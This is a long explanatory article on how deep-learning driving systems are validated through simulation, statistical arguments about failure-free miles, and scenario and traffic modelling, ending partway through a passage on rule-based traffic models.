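# Simulation testing and safety evidence for deep-learning systems in safety-critical use

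## What has to be shown before a learned system is deployed

Deep learning builds software from examples. Engineers collect many recorded cases of a task, and a training procedure adjusts a deep neural network (a large mathematical function arranged in layers) until its outputs come close to the recorded ones. Such software now drives cars and reads medical scans, and some of it advises pilots. These uses are safety-critical. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) write in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* that failures can have serious consequences, such as loss of life and property. Somebody therefore has to show that the system is safe enough before it goes into service. Engineers use the term assurance for justified confidence, backed by checkable evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A growing share of that evidence comes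 from simulation, and simulation testing is most advanced for self-driving cars.

### A car that steers from camera images

In *End to End Learning for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Bojarski, Del Testa and colleagues at the chip maker NVIDIA described a car that steered itself using one neural network and one forward-facing camera. The network took in the pixels of a camera image and put out a steering command. It had nine layers and about 250,000 parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. To train it, the team recorded about 72 hours of people driving, mostly in central New Jersey, by day and night and in fog, rain and snow. For each image, the training procedure compared the network's steering command with the human driver's and changed the parameters to reduce the squared difference.

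A network trained only on good human driving slowly drifts off the road, because such driving contains few examples of recovering from a mistake. So the engineers added artificially shifted and rotated images, as if the car had strayed, and paired each with a steering command that would bring the car back within two seconds.

They tested the network in a simulator before letting it drive on a road. The simulator replayed recorded video and warped each frame to show roughly what the camera would have seen if the network had been steering. This was an early, simple form of closed-loop simulation, in which the system's actions change what happens next. Whenever the virtual car strayed more than a metre from the lane centre, the simulator counted an intervention and put the car back. The team subtracted six seconds from the total time for each intervention and reported the remaining share as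 "autonomy", so ten interventions in 600 seconds gave 90%. On a typical real drive from Holmdel to Atlantic Highlands, the car steered itself about 98% of the time, excluding lane changes and turns. It also drove ten miles of the Garden State Parkway with no interventions.

Autonomy of 98% is impressive for 72 hours of data, but it is very weak evidence of safety. By the simulator's formula, it would mean one intervention every five minutes. The other cars in the replayed video could not react to the network's driving, and the image warping treated everything below the horizon as flat ground, which distorted cars, poles and trees. Bojarski and colleagues did not claim that the car was ready for the public, and they listed methods for verifying the network's robustness as future work.

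Driving software has traditionally had separate parts for perception (working out from sensor data what is around the car), planning (choosing a path) and control (turning the path into steering, throttle and braking). NVIDIA's network has no such division, a design engineers call end-to-end. The network's later layers work something like a controller, but Bojarski and colleagues noted that training all the layers together leaves no clean break between those that extract features and those that steer. End-to-end design was a research curiosity in 2016, but *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) argues that it is now replacing the modular pipeline as the dominant engineering and commercial strategy. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes some current designs that keep perception and prediction stages inside a larger trainable system, some with no explicit perception task,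 and some that build on models trained on both images and language.

### What is under test, and where

A company that wants to sell such a car has to make a safety case for the complete automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task within stated conditions. When this system is tested, it is called the system under test or, in driving research, the ego vehicle. Testing each component separately is not enough. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), who used NVIDIA's design as one of two test drivers in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, pointed out that flaws in complex systems routinely occur where components meet. Testing also has to include the environment, because a rule such as "do not hit pedestrians" involves the pedestrians as well as the car and cannot be checked by looking at the car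 alone.

Engineers distinguish verification from validation. Verification is proving that a system meets its written requirements, and validation is ensuring that it fulfils its purpose where people will use it. A car can pass verification but fail validation if the requirements left something out.

Black-box testing uses only a system's inputs and outputs. Corso and colleagues apply the term "black box" to any system too complex to reason about explicitly, so a network can be a black box even to an owner who can read every parameter. They note that researchers have formally verified properties of small networks by analysing the weights, but that networks with millions or billions of parameters are generally too large for this.

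The "stated conditions" are called the operational design domain (ODD), and any claim that a car is safe holds only within them. The US National Transportation Safety Board described one ODD in its accident report on a test car that Uber was running in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018. Uber allowed its driving system to operate on mapped routes, at up to 45 mph, on urban and rural roads but not highways, and in most weather except heavy rain and snow. The software prevented anyone from switching the system on outside the mapped routes, but the human operator was responsible for observing the other limits. Uber set no limit on lighting. A draft UN regulation would have manufacturers describe lighting in the ODD, along with geography, road type, speed limits, weather and surrounding traffic, according to a summary by the law firm Sidley, *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

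### Why conventional safety engineering fits badly

The car industry already has a method for making software safe. Its main standard, ISO 26262, starts from hazards, such as following another vehicle too closely. Engineers set a safety goal for each hazard, refine the goals into requirements for hardware and software, write the code, and check each stage against the one before. The standard lists 83 software methods and requires more rigour for higher risks. A reviewer should then be able to trace a piece of code back through design and requirement to the hazard it guards against.

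Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that a trained network breaks this trail in two places. There is often no complete specification to trace back to. Recognising a pedestrian, for example, is hard to specify because people learn such categories partly from examples, and rules capture them only in part, which is why engineers turned to machine learning for the job. The training examples cannot replace the missing specification, because a specification covers every possible input, perhaps infinitely many, while a training set is a finite sample that may contain few of the dangerous cases and may become outdated as the world changes.

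A second problem is that the code is hard to review. A network's behaviour comes from its parameters, and a person who reads them learns almost nothing about what the car will do. *Explaining How a Deep Neural Network Trained with End-to-End Learning Steers* (2017) presents a method for finding which parts of an image most influenced the NVIDIA network's steering. These included lane markings and other cars, but also bushes along the edge of the road, a cue that no engineer had programmed. Such findings are useful, but they do not give a reviewer a rule to approve.

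Salay and Czarnecki estimated how much of the verification and testing in ISO 26262 would still apply to a component that lacks either a specification or a readable implementation. They weighted each method by how strongly the standard recommends it. By this measure, about half of the verification methods and half of the testing methods still apply without a specification. With a specification but no readable implementation, 26% of verification and 97% of testing still apply. These scores are rough because they reflect recommendations rather than the number of faults each method catches. They also assume that only one of the two things is missing, while a camera-to-steering network largely lacks both. Still, they help explain why the field has relied so heavily on testing, which does not require anyone to understand the network but does require some statement of what counts as failure.

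An incomplete specification can contribute to a death, as it did when Uber's self-driving car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe on the night of 18 March 2018. She was pushing a bicycle across the road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB found that the system had detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It first classified her as a vehicle, and later also as an unknown object and a bicyclist. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded its record of her earlier movement, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. It did not assign an explicit goal of crossing the road to pedestrians who were away from crosswalks. Fortune (2019) quoted the investigators' conclusion that "the system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians."

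The crash had other causes. The operator was looking at her phone, and Uber had disabled the emergency braking that Volvo had built into the car. The tracking history was discarded because of a design choice that Uber later reversed, not because of deep learning. But the driving system reported no sensor or system failure during the trip. ISO 26262 deals with malfunctions, whereas this system worked as designed in a situation its designers had not provided for. In 2018 a companion standard for such cases, on the "safety of the intended functionality", was still in development.

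Networks pose an added difficulty because a small change in the input can alter the output. Much of the research on proving properties of networks tries to show that no slight perturbation of a single image changes its label. O'Kelly and colleagues doubted that this approach carries over to driving, because a change in the scene often should change the label. For example, a distant child stepping off a kerb may alter only a few pixels. They also doubted that checks around individual images could cover a meaningful share of what a car will encounter.

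### Real roads, formal proof and simulation

If reviewing the code is not enough, the evidence must come from other sources. O'Kelly and colleagues compared three. Real-world testing, with a human ready to take over, exposes the car to conditions that nobody thought to write down, and they called it "in some sense a gold standard". It also puts the public at risk, as the crash in Tempe showed in the same year. Serious accidents are so rare that a convincing record could take hundreds of millions of miles, or in some cases hundreds of billions.

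Formal verification can give a stronger guarantee than any test. A verification procedure considers every possible execution of a system and returns either a proof that the system never violates its specification or a counterexample. The procedure needs a usable mathematical description of the system's inner workings, which a large network does not provide. The computation is also very hard. A car combines continuous motion with discrete decisions, and for such systems the general verification problem is largely undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case.

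A proof also needs an exact specification, and some fields have one. Corso and colleagues give an example from aviation: two aircraft must never be less than 500 feet apart horizontally and less than 100 feet apart vertically at the same time. Correct driving is harder to specify. O'Kelly and colleagues imagine a self-driving car that safely escapes an out-of-control truck approaching from behind by running a red light. Whether the car acted correctly depends on how much it endangered people nearby and on whether the specification forbids the manoeuvre outright. An exception for trucks would need further exceptions. The specification also cannot simply require that the car never crash, because any car can be hit as a result of someone else's bad driving. A proof would have to exclude crashes for which the car is not to blame, and people disagree about which those are.

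Their own answer was to stop asking whether the car is correct and ask how often it gets into danger. Let *X* be one simulated situation, drawn from a base distribution *P*₀, a probability model of ordinary traffic. Let *f*(*X*) be a measure of safety, such as the shortest time to collision during the run. The quantity of interest is then

*p* = *P*₀( *f*(*X*) ≤ γ ),

the probability that the measure falls to some danger threshold γ or below. A simulator can estimate this for a complete car, neural networks included, without looking inside it. Many copies can run in parallel, faster than real time, and nobody gets hurt.

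The estimate of *p* depends on the traffic model *P*₀. If *P*₀ has too few reckless drivers, *p* will be wrong, although the search may still find dangerous situations that engineers can learn from. Part of the specification problem also remains in the choice of *f*. The 2018 simulator measured time to collision from the centre of the car, so it scored sideswipes as more dangerous than front-end or rear-end collisions, even though no one had decided that they were worse.

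This comparison comes from people who had built a simulator, so it may favour simulation. They concede, though, that proofs about parts of the car hold up even when traffic changes, which is when a simulated probability is weakest, and they regarded the two approaches as complementary. They offered their open-source simulator as a step towards "understanding how to reliably deploy deep-learning systems in safety-critical applications", and thought it unlikely that any single method would be enough for certification.

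*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports that the public evidence on end-to-end driving still consists mostly of benchmark scores, and that formal verification of these systems is much less developed. According to the paper, practical systems will probably need separate mechanisms that monitor or constrain the learned planner while the car is running.

### From a scenario to a car on the road

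In practice, developers combine methods. They start with a scenario, a described sequence of situations such as another car cutting in on a motorway. Engineers decide which speeds and gaps to try and how common each is in real traffic. A simulator then runs the scenario many times with the complete driving system in the loop. Engineers use some runs for falsification, the search for any case in which the system violates a safety requirement. They use others to estimate how often the system would fail, which requires special statistical methods because failures are rare.

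An estimate from a simulator is only as reliable as the simulator, so the next step is to compare simulated results with results from the track and the road. This comparison establishes simulation credibility, the degree to which a simulator has been shown to be accurate enough for the claim it supports. It has to include the traffic model as well as the physics and the camera images, because if the simulated drivers are unrealistically polite, even a million runs will give a precise but wrong estimate.

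The developer then assembles the results into a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a stated setting. An authority decides whether to accept it. This process is now being written into regulation. According to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026), the UN forum for vehicle regulations adopted international rules for driverless systems on 24 June 2026. The rules are built around a safety case and a safety management system, which is a company's audited processes for managing safety from design to retirement. UN News (2026) reports that manufacturers must support their claims with simulation, track tests and real-world trials, and that virtual test tools must meet strict credibility criteria.

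The same rules require manufacturers to keep monitoring and reporting how their vehicles perform in service after approval. The draft that Sidley summarised also requires them to investigate safety-relevant occurrences and use the findings to refine their list of hazards, which gives engineers new scenarios to simulate.

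## How much failure-free operation a safety claim needs

Suppose a self-driving car causes deaths at a constant rate of *r* per mile, and each mile is independent of the others. The probability that it drives *n* miles without a death is then exp(−*rn*). To claim that the true rate is below *r*, a tester needs a clean record so long that a car with rate *r* would probably have spoiled it. At the customary 95% confidence, "probably" means 19 times out of 20, so

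exp(−*rn*) = 0.05, which gives *n* = ln 20 / *r* ≈ 3/*r*.

In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles that Americans drove. Showing that a system matches that rate takes about 275 million miles without a death. Some road-vehicle rules set a target per hour instead. For a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the same formula gives 30 million hours, or 900 million miles at 30 mph, which is about three times as far because the target is about three times as strict.

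The 95% confidence level means that a car exactly at the limit would pass the test only one time in 20. It is not the probability that the car is safe enough. At 50% confidence, which the car industry sometimes uses for components, the test would need only 64 million miles. One death during the test raises the 95% requirement from 275 million miles to about 435 million.

The formula also assumes that the car, the roads and the weather stay the same. It is doubtful, too, that the miles are independent, since a car that repeats an easy route is hardly taking a new test each time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) models an assessor who has this doubt. Oddly, a record containing some failures can eventually support near-certain confidence in this model, presumably because the failures are evidence that the miles were different tests.

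### Showing that a car is safer than human drivers

In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the US research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how much failure-free driving it would take to show that self-driving cars match a human benchmark. They also calculated how much driving it would take to measure the cars' failure rate to within 20%, and to show that the cars are 20% better than human drivers. They made each calculation for deaths, injuries and crashes, at 95% confidence.

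| Miles needed to | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| match the human rate, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| measure the rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| show a rate 20% below the human one | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

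A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. No known fleet was that large in 2016. Fleets have grown a great deal since, which shortens the time needed but doesn't change the required mileage.

Showing a modest improvement over human drivers takes 40 times as many miles as a clean run because the clean-run figure assumes that the car causes no deaths during the test. A car that is 20% safer than human drivers, with 0.872 deaths per 100 million miles, would cause 2.4 deaths on average over 275 million miles and would have only a 9% chance of causing none. The test therefore barely distinguishes this car, which would fail about nine times in ten, from a car no better than a human driver, which would fail 19 times in 20.

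Separating them means counting deaths until the difference stands out from chance. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 124 deaths and the better car about 99. Chance alone moves a count of 99 up or down by about 10, so a gap of 25 is just enough. In Kalra and Paddock's formula,

*n* = *λ* × [(1.645 + 0.842) / (*h* − *λ*)]²,

*h* is the human failure rate and *λ* is the car's. The value 1.645 sets the confidence level at 95%, and 0.842 gives a truly better car an 80% chance of passing. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap between the rates, small improvements take many more miles to prove. Proving a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles.

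Even these figures are optimistic, because they treat the human rate as known and fixed. That rate fell from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, so it could change again during a long test. A regulator could set a weaker standard, such as showing that the car is not much worse than a human driver, and Kalra and Paddock accept that this might take fewer miles. But they concluded that test driving alone could not supply the evidence on fatalities and injuries before cars went on sale, and they listed simulation among the methods that should supplement test driving.

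### The older argument from aircraft and reactors

Software engineers had met this problem decades earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour mission must not exceed 10⁻⁹. A system that just meets this limit fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, so the average wait for one failure would be over a million years with one copy under test, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

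Butler and Finelli of NASA then examined two proposed ways around this problem. One was to fix each bug as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement so far. They fitted a trend to data from an earlier experiment and found that one program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But each successive bug causes failures less often, and finding the 23rd alone would take about 340,000 years.

The other proposal was redundancy. If three teams write the same program separately and the system takes a majority vote, two versions have to fail together to cause a wrong answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, the system fails about three times in a trillion. That would solve the problem, but it depends on the failures being independent. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than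 independence would predict. If two versions failed together once in ten million hours, a tester who watched for 100 years would probably never see it.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached the same conclusion using a Bayesian argument, in which an assessor starts with a prior belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence comes in. An assessor who starts with no opinion and then sees a system run for *t* hours without failure should give it only a 50:50 chance of running another *t* hours without failure. A thousand failure-free hours therefore support only even odds of another thousand, far short of a claim about a billion hours. To claim more, the assessor needs a strong prior belief that the system is reliable, justified by evidence from outside the test.

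They doubted that other evidence could be that strong. Suppose a company's development method has produced eight systems and all eight met their targets. An assessor with no other information should expect the ninth to succeed with probability (8 + 1)/(8 + 2), or 90%, which leaves a one-in-ten chance that it misses its target.

One solution was to require less reliability from the software. According to Littlewood and Strigini, British nuclear guidelines did not let anyone assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, so a reactor also needed separate safety mechanisms. By the zero-failure formula, about 30,000 demands without a failure would support a claim of that failure rate, which is a feasible test.

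Driving is an easier case than aircraft control because the death rate with human drivers, about 3 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 mph, is thousands of times higher than the rate in Butler and Finelli's example. Running in real time, 10,000 simulated cars would cover thirty million hours in 125 days. Importance sampling, which simulates dangerous cases more often and corrects for their added frequency, can cut the number of runs much further. Whether a simulated hour can count as a real one is then a bigger obstacle than the number of hours.

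### What prior evidence can contribute

There is usually some evidence about a car's safety before road testing begins. Simulation results may be available, and some of the car's safety equipment may be simple enough to verify by conventional means. Bayesian statistics can take this evidence into account, but the assessor normally has to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify probabilities in such detail, and the result depends heavily on them when a test produces no failures.

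Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a limited statement from the assessor, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is below this level". Infinitely many probability distributions fit that statement, and the method uses the one that gives the lowest final confidence. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied it to the American road death rate. In their example, engineers aim to build a car 100 times safer than human drivers and, before the road test, are 90% confident that they have succeeded. They want to claim, with 95% confidence, only that the car is at least as safe as a human driver.

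The worst case consistent with that belief has two parts. With 90% probability the car only just meets the engineering goal, and with 10% probability it is only just worse than a human driver, which makes its faults as hard as possible to expose. Write *p* for the human rate and *ε* for the goal. After *n* miles without a death, the odds that the car is acceptable are

9 × exp[(*p* − *ε*)*n*].

The odds start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1. Solving for *n* gives 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million in the RAND report. If the engineers start with only 10% confidence in their goal, the answer is 476 million miles. (The two approaches mean different things by "confidence", so the comparison is only rough.)

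The saving comes entirely from the 90%, and this is where I would expect a regulator to push hardest.

The prior belief is about a rate of roughly one death in nine billion miles, which no road test could check. In *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, a talk reporting work with two colleagues, Strigini (2025) observed that expensive analyses that claim accidents are improbable enough are often wrong. Conservative inference guards against unjustified detail in the prior belief, but not against a prior belief that is too high.

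The method cannot support a claim of safety better than the engineering goal, however far the vehicles drive without failure, because the assessor stated no belief about anything better. After deaths, it also requires much more driving than standard Bayesian priors do. Zhao and colleagues calculated that supporting a fatality rate 20% below the human rate after 43 deaths would take about 6 billion miles with standard priors and 79 billion with the conservative method.

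### After a software update

Developers change their software during testing, and each new version starts with no miles driven. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that even a bug fix can introduce a new fault, with no limit to how much worse it could be than the original. They also noted that for some large systems, a further fix eventually became as likely to reduce reliability as to improve it.

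The old record can still count if there is reason to believe the new version is no worse. Zhao and colleagues continued their example with a car that had driven 69 million miles without a death before an update. If the assessor is certain the new version is no worse, the claim stands without further driving. At 99% confidence, the new version must drive about 19 million miles without a death, and at 80% it must drive about 170 million, more than the old version needed.

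That last figure follows from the assessor's stated beliefs, even though it looks like a mistake. The assessor had a direct belief that the old version met the engineering goal. For the new version, the assessor has only a comparison with the old one, and a 20% doubt about that comparison. In the worst case consistent with that doubt, the old version was nearly perfect and the update made it much worse. More failure-free miles on the old version cannot rule this out, and beyond a certain point they make it seem more likely.

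Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, also let the assessor directly state a belief about safety after the change. In their example, the same car moves from winter to summer driving. With 90% confidence that summer is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios count as much as about 120 summer ones. If the car already has 200 failure-free summer scenarios, the 1,000 winter ones raise confidence in the safety claim from 84% to about 90%, and more winter driving would add little. They based the 90% confidence that summer is no worse on a fall in the share of adverse scenarios from 14% to 9%, but they used judgement to turn those shares into a confidence level. They left software updates to future work.

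Updates are harder to justify for a neural network because retraining can change every parameter, so an engineer cannot inspect a few changed lines and argue that the rest is as safe as before. Running both versions through the same simulated scenarios gives some evidence that the new one is no worse, but only in situations that the scenarios include. Engineers can also argue that a separate, simpler safety system has not changed and still catches most of the network's mistakes.

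A developer can also deploy autonomous cars in stages, claiming at each stage only that the cars will probably get through a limited period ahead without failure. Safe operation in that period then supports a stronger claim for the next. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes this scheme, which is by Bishop and colleagues and is called "confidence bootstrapping". The public still bears some risk, but less of it falls in the early period, when there is the least evidence.

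### Counting crashes instead of deaths

Crashes are about 170 times as common as deaths in the American figures, so a tester can estimate their rate much sooner. Bishop (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a post to a system-safety mailing list, suggested counting crashes for this reason. He argued that seat belts and airbags stop many crashes from becoming fatal, and that driverless cars will still have them. He estimated that the test would require about one million miles, or 100 cars driving 10,000 miles each.

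The death rate equals the crash rate multiplied by the share of crashes that kill. A self-driving car might halve the number of crashes by never getting distracted in slow traffic, yet still misjudge a rare situation at speed. If its crashes were twice as likely to kill, the number of deaths would stay the same. Testers who count crashes to avoid waiting for deaths would still have to wait for them to measure how deadly the crashes are. Seat belts and airbags also don't protect people outside the car, such as Elaine Herzberg in Tempe.

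Injuries are a better guide to deaths than crashes are, and serious injuries are better still, but more severe outcomes are rarer, so measuring their rate takes more miles. The car can record airbag deployments automatically, although it can kill a pedestrian without setting off an airbag. Hard braking is much more frequent but a much weaker guide. It may mean that the car detected a hazard late or that it responded correctly to somebody else's mistake, and a developer could lower the count by making the car brake less readily.

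Human takeovers have a similar weakness, since they depend on the human's caution as well as the car's performance. Zhao and colleagues reject extrapolating a falling takeover rate into a safety claim, although they consider such forecasts useful for planning.

The human benchmark is also uncertain. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that 60% of crashes and 25% of injuries go unreported, and say the true rate could be 382 crashes per 100 million miles, about twice the reported 190. A test fleet may log every scrape, so comparing it with reported human crashes can make it look worse than it is. Using the higher estimate instead can make the fleet look better than it is if that estimate is too high.

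A safety monitor inside the car can fail by intervening when nothing is wrong or by missing a real danger. Salako and Muhammad found that when records do not separate these two kinds of failure, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even while trying to use the data conservatively.

Data on less severe events can therefore show that a car is unsafe more easily than that it is safe. A high injury rate is reason enough to stop a deployment, but a low crash rate supports a claim about deaths only as far as someone can defend the link between crashes and deaths. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, a reply to Bishop on the same list, added that the million miles would count only "under the same range and frequency of conditions" that human drivers face, which rules out a million miles driven only on quiet, dry roads.

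## Choosing what to simulate: scenarios and traffic models

In a simulator, engineers have to choose the mix of easy and dangerous situations, which traffic determines on a real road. They decide which situations to include, how often each one arises and how the other drivers behave. A simulated crash rate therefore depends on those choices as much as on the car.

### One cut-in at three levels of detail

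PEGASUS, a German research project that ran from 2016 to 2019, developed common tests for a "highway chauffeur", a system that drives a car on motorways at up to 130 km/h. Form's *PEGASUS Method for Assessment of Highly Automated Driving Function* lists 17 partners, including BMW, Daimler and Volkswagen, and a budget of about €34.5 million. The project described scenarios at three levels of detail (functional, logical and concrete), which Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer (2018) define in *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles*.

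A functional scenario is a description in words, such as "a car in the lane to the right moves into the ego vehicle's lane, ahead of it", which experts can discuss but a computer cannot run.

A logical scenario replaces the words with parameters and gives each one a range. For a cut-in of this kind, *Make Full Use of Testing Information* (2025) varies the gap at the start of the run from 30 to 110 metres, the duration of the lane change from two to three seconds, and the other car's speed. The lane change always begins three seconds into the run. *Few-Shot Scenario Testing for Autonomous Vehicles Based on Neighborhood Coverage and Similarity* (2024) uses only two parameters, both measured at the moment of the lane change: the gap, which is up to 90 metres, and its rate of change, which ranges from closing at 20 metres per second to opening at 10. The two papers' distance ranges are not comparable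 because they measure the gap at different moments.

A concrete scenario fixes one value for every parameter. *Toward Generating Sufficiently Valid Test Case Results* (2021) gives an example in which another car passes the ego vehicle and starts to change lanes when the gap reaches 20 metres. A concrete scenario becomes a test case when the expected behaviour is added, which in this example is that the ego vehicle brakes slightly.

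One logical scenario can produce a very large number of concrete ones. The example in Form's slides, a car approaching the end of a traffic jam in the rain, has ten parameters, including the jam's speed (0 to 30 km/h), the ego vehicle's speed (80 to 130 km/h) and the size of the raindrops. Testing every combination of ten values for each parameter would take ten billion runs.

Menzel and colleagues allow, but do not require, a logical scenario to include a probability distribution for each parameter. Engineers need these distributions to calculate a failure rate, but not to search for failures.

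### Languages and sources

A simulator needs the scenario in a form it can execute. ASAM OpenSCENARIO is an industry-standard file format for listing the road users, their manoeuvres and the triggers that start each manoeuvre. *The ConScenD Dataset* (2021) converts recorded motorway traffic into standard scenario files, in which each cut-in begins at a set distance from the car under test. A time-based trigger would be less reliable, because the car under test controls its own speed and might be too far back for the lane change to matter.

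A program in Scenic, a research language developed at the University of California, Berkeley, describes a distribution of scenes. An engineer can write that a car starts between 20 and 40 metres ahead in the next lane, and each run draws a distance from that range. The programmer sets the probabilities, so they match real traffic only if they are based on measurements of it.

Some scenarios come from crash records, which contain situations that have hurt people. But most of these are situations that human drivers handled badly, and a self-driving car may have trouble with different ones. Other scenarios come from fleet logs and roadside cameras, which record few crashes but a lot of ordinary driving. Zlocki (2019), describing the PEGASUS database, says that real traffic data can reveal, among other things, how often scenarios occur and how well human drivers perform.

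Experts can add situations that no log contains by starting from a possible injury and asking what could lead to it. *Evidence-based derivation of base scenarios for the highway*, a German project, combined this approach with data. An international workshop of experts added scenarios and complicating factors to the project's list, and the researchers then showed that software could find the scenarios in motorway recordings. PEGASUS also planned drives on public roads that were not tied to its list of scenarios. Form's diagram of the method labels the findings from such drives "surprises" and shows the measured data returning to the database.

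Finding scenarios in logs requires an exact definition of each. In work at Mercedes-Benz, Reichenbächer, Rasch and colleagues (2022) defined cut-ins in *Identifying Scenarios in Field Data to Enable Validation of Highly Automated Driving*. They count a lane change only if the centre of the other car ends up more than 35% of a lane width from the lane markings. Anyone using the resulting frequency needs to know that it excludes cars that drift partway over the line and then return, even though these might force the ego vehicle to brake.

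### The base distribution

The base distribution *P*₀, the simulator's probability model of traffic, covers the road users' starting positions and speeds, the way they drive and, if the simulator varies it, the weather. For cut-ins described by parameters *x*, the probability of a crash is

*P*(crash) = Σ *P*(crash | *x*) × *p*₀(*x*),

where the sum runs over all the kinds of cut-in and *p*₀(*x*) is the share of each kind in real traffic. The simulator estimates the first factor by running the car. The second has to come from traffic data.

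A car's failure rate in simulation depends on which scenarios the engineers chose, so a car that fails in 2% of 10,000 scenarios can't be assumed to crash at that rate on the road. The car may be excellent if they chose the hardest cases they could find, but the same result would be worrying if they chose mostly empty roads.

Hungar (2018), in *Formalizing scenarios for safety testing*, writes risk as a sum over harmful events, where each term is the event's frequency times the probability that the car fails to avoid an accident times the severity of the result. Suppose a car meets one cut-in every 1,000 miles and crashes in one of every 100,000 cut-ins. Cut-ins then contribute one crash per 100 million miles. If cut-ins are really three times as common, they contribute three crashes over that distance, and more simulation will not reveal the error in the assumed frequency.

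Engineers can count cut-ins correctly but misjudge what share of them are very close. Suppose they assume that 1% are very close, that one in 1,000 of these ends in a crash, and that the rest are harmless. This again gives one crash per 100,000 cut-ins. If the true share of very close cut-ins is 3%, there will be three times as many crashes as they estimated.

Errors can be even larger when crash probability and scenario frequency are based on different definitions of the scenario. *Scenario-based assessment of automated driving systems* (2024) reports 2,992 cut-ins in drone recordings of more than 100,000 vehicles. Only 362 met a stricter definition, which required the other car to be at least 5% slower than the ego vehicle and less than two seconds ahead of it. An engineer who measured the crash probability on the 362 and multiplied it by the frequency of all 2,992 could overstate the number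 of crashes about eightfold. Using the probability from all 2,992 with the frequency of the 362 could understate it by the same factor.

### Learning a base distribution from highway recordings

O'Kelly and colleagues learned part of their *P*₀ from NGSIM, a set of traffic recordings published by the US Department of Transportation. They used video from Interstate 80 in Emeryville, California, and rebuilt about two kilometres of that road in their simulator. Each run included the ego vehicle and five other cars.

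NVIDIA's engineers found that a network trained only to predict a driver's next action recovers badly from its own mistakes. O'Kelly and colleagues instead used generative adversarial imitation learning, which trains two networks against each other. One network drives, and the other estimates whether each pair of situation and action came from a real driver or from the first network. The driving network receives a reward when its actions pass as human. Because it trains in simulation, it also learns to recover from its own small mistakes.

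The trained driver takes in its own speed, its position in the lane and 20 simulated laser measurements of its surroundings. Its network has two hidden layers, the second with 100 units. The four outputs are a mean and a variance for each of the throttle and steering commands, and the driver draws each command at random from the distribution they define.

One network gives only one style of driving, so the team trained several and fitted a multivariate normal distribution, the many-dimensional version of the bell curve, to their weights. They let only the last layer vary. It has 404 numbers, which matches 100 weights and one constant for each of the four outputs. The team had too few trained networks to estimate directly how all these weights vary together, with fewer networks than weights, so they used the graphical lasso, which assumes that most pairs of weights have no direct link.

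Each run begins by drawing a new set of 404 weights. In the published formula, the five surrounding cars share these weights, so traffic can be more aggressive overall in some runs, but one car cannot have a reckless driving style while the others are calm. This is a limitation because a single bad driver is a common reason to brake.

O'Kelly and colleagues chose the starting conditions themselves rather than taking them from the recordings. Cars begin 80 to 120 metres along the road, at 10 to 20 metres per second, with middle values most likely. Their *P*₀ therefore combines a learned model of behaviour with assumed starting positions and speeds, and the failure probability applies to one run of this scene. Converting it to crashes per mile on American highways would require knowing how often traffic looks like this.

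Earlier researchers had compared simulated drivers trained in this way with the NGSIM recordings and found realistic speeds, accelerations, lane-change rates and hard-braking rates. This is good evidence about ordinary traffic, but weaker evidence about the unusual behaviour that precedes most serious crashes. The recordings also contain only people driving among other people, and O'Kelly and colleagues acknowledge that such data don't show how people drive around autonomous cars.

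### Replayed, rule-based and learned traffic

A simpler approach is to replay the recorded traffic exactly. Every movement is then one a person really made, so for the first moments of a run the traffic is as realistic as it can be. It can become unrealistic when the ego vehicle does something the recorded car did not. If the ego vehicle brakes earlier, for example, the car behind may drive into it because that car only follows its recorded path.

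Dangerous situations can also disappear in simulation. *Toward a Full-Stack Co-Simulation Platform for Testing of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) tested a cut-in in which the gap in the original data was seven metres. When Apollo, an open-source driving system, controlled the ego vehicle, the gap at the start of the manoeuvre was about 36 metres, which the paper attributes to Apollo detecting the other car and slowing down. Slowing down may have been good driving, but the run no longer tests a seven-metre cut-in.

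Rule-based drivers do react. The widely used Intelligent Driver Model sets a car's acceleration to

*a* × [1 − (*v*/*v*₀)⁴ − (*s**/*s*)²],

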